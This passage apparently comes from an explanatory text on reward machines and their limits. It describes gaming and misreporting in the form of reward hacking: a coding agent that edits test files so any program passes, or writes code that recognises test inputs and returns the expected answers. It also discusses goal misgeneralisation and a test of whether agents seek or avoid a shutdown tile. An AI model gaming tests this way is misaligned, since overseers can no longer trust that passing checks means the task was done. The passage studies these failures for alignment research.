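The detection works because Roth and colleagues knew every planted hack in advance. "The agent has read the solution file" is in effect a proposition, and a reward machine could end the episode as a failure when it becomes true. The machine could not do this for a hack that nobody anticipated, because nobody would have defined a proposition for it.

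Suppose a coding agent is rewarded for passing all the tests, and it edits the tests so that any program passes. A reward machine with the extra proposition "the agent has changed a test file" can withhold the reward from then on, even if the agent restores the file before the final check. But the agent could also write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Detecting this would require another proposition that is much harder to define.

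Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give a general reason to expect such gaps. They argue that every practical evaluator reduces a complex human goal to a simpler signal, so good and bad behaviour can get the same score. Training pushes the model toward whichever is easier. They count programs that check answers among these evaluators, since a correct answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

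The argument applies to reward machines too, since a simple machine gives the same rewards to any two histories with the same labels. An author can choose labels that keep everything relevant to visiting three objects, but nobody knows a short list of propositions that would keep everything relevant to a goal such as giving truthful and helpful advice. A machine can still enforce particular requirements within such a task, such as getting approval before deleting a file.

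### A correct reward and what the agent learns

Even a perfect reward only determines how training scores behaviour. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on AI alignment, distinguishes specification gaming, where the reward is wrong, from goal misgeneralisation, where a trained agent pursues a goal that only coincided with the reward during training.

Suppose the objects in the three-object grid never move during training. Even with a correct reward machine, an agent that has learned to go to (2, 2), (7, 2) and (7, 7) earns exactly as much as one that has learned to look for red, green and blue. If someone then moves the red object, the first agent still goes to (2, 2), and the machine correctly stays in "None". The agent was never in that cell with the machine in that state during training, so it has learned nothing about what to do next.

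Varying the positions during training would remove this particular ambiguity. The machine also remains useful after training. If the labels are accurate, it shows that the agent has not completed the task, whatever the agent has learned to pursue.

Poor results in a new setting do not by themselves show that an agent has learned the wrong goal. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one cell. The agents' average return fell below −70, and some ran straight into the lava. They may have learned a route instead of a goal, or failed to recognise the new layout.

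Good results can be misleading too. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's tests, an agent should neither seek nor avoid a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the hidden measure, about the maximum, but its reasoning showed that it had walked onto the tile because it mistook the tile for an item to collect.

*Reward Function Design* adds that when an agent plans ahead, it chooses between plans using its learned estimates of their value. The reward can correct those estimates only after the agent has carried out a plan. For example, a reward machine penalizes the agent for breaking a decoration only after the decoration is broken.
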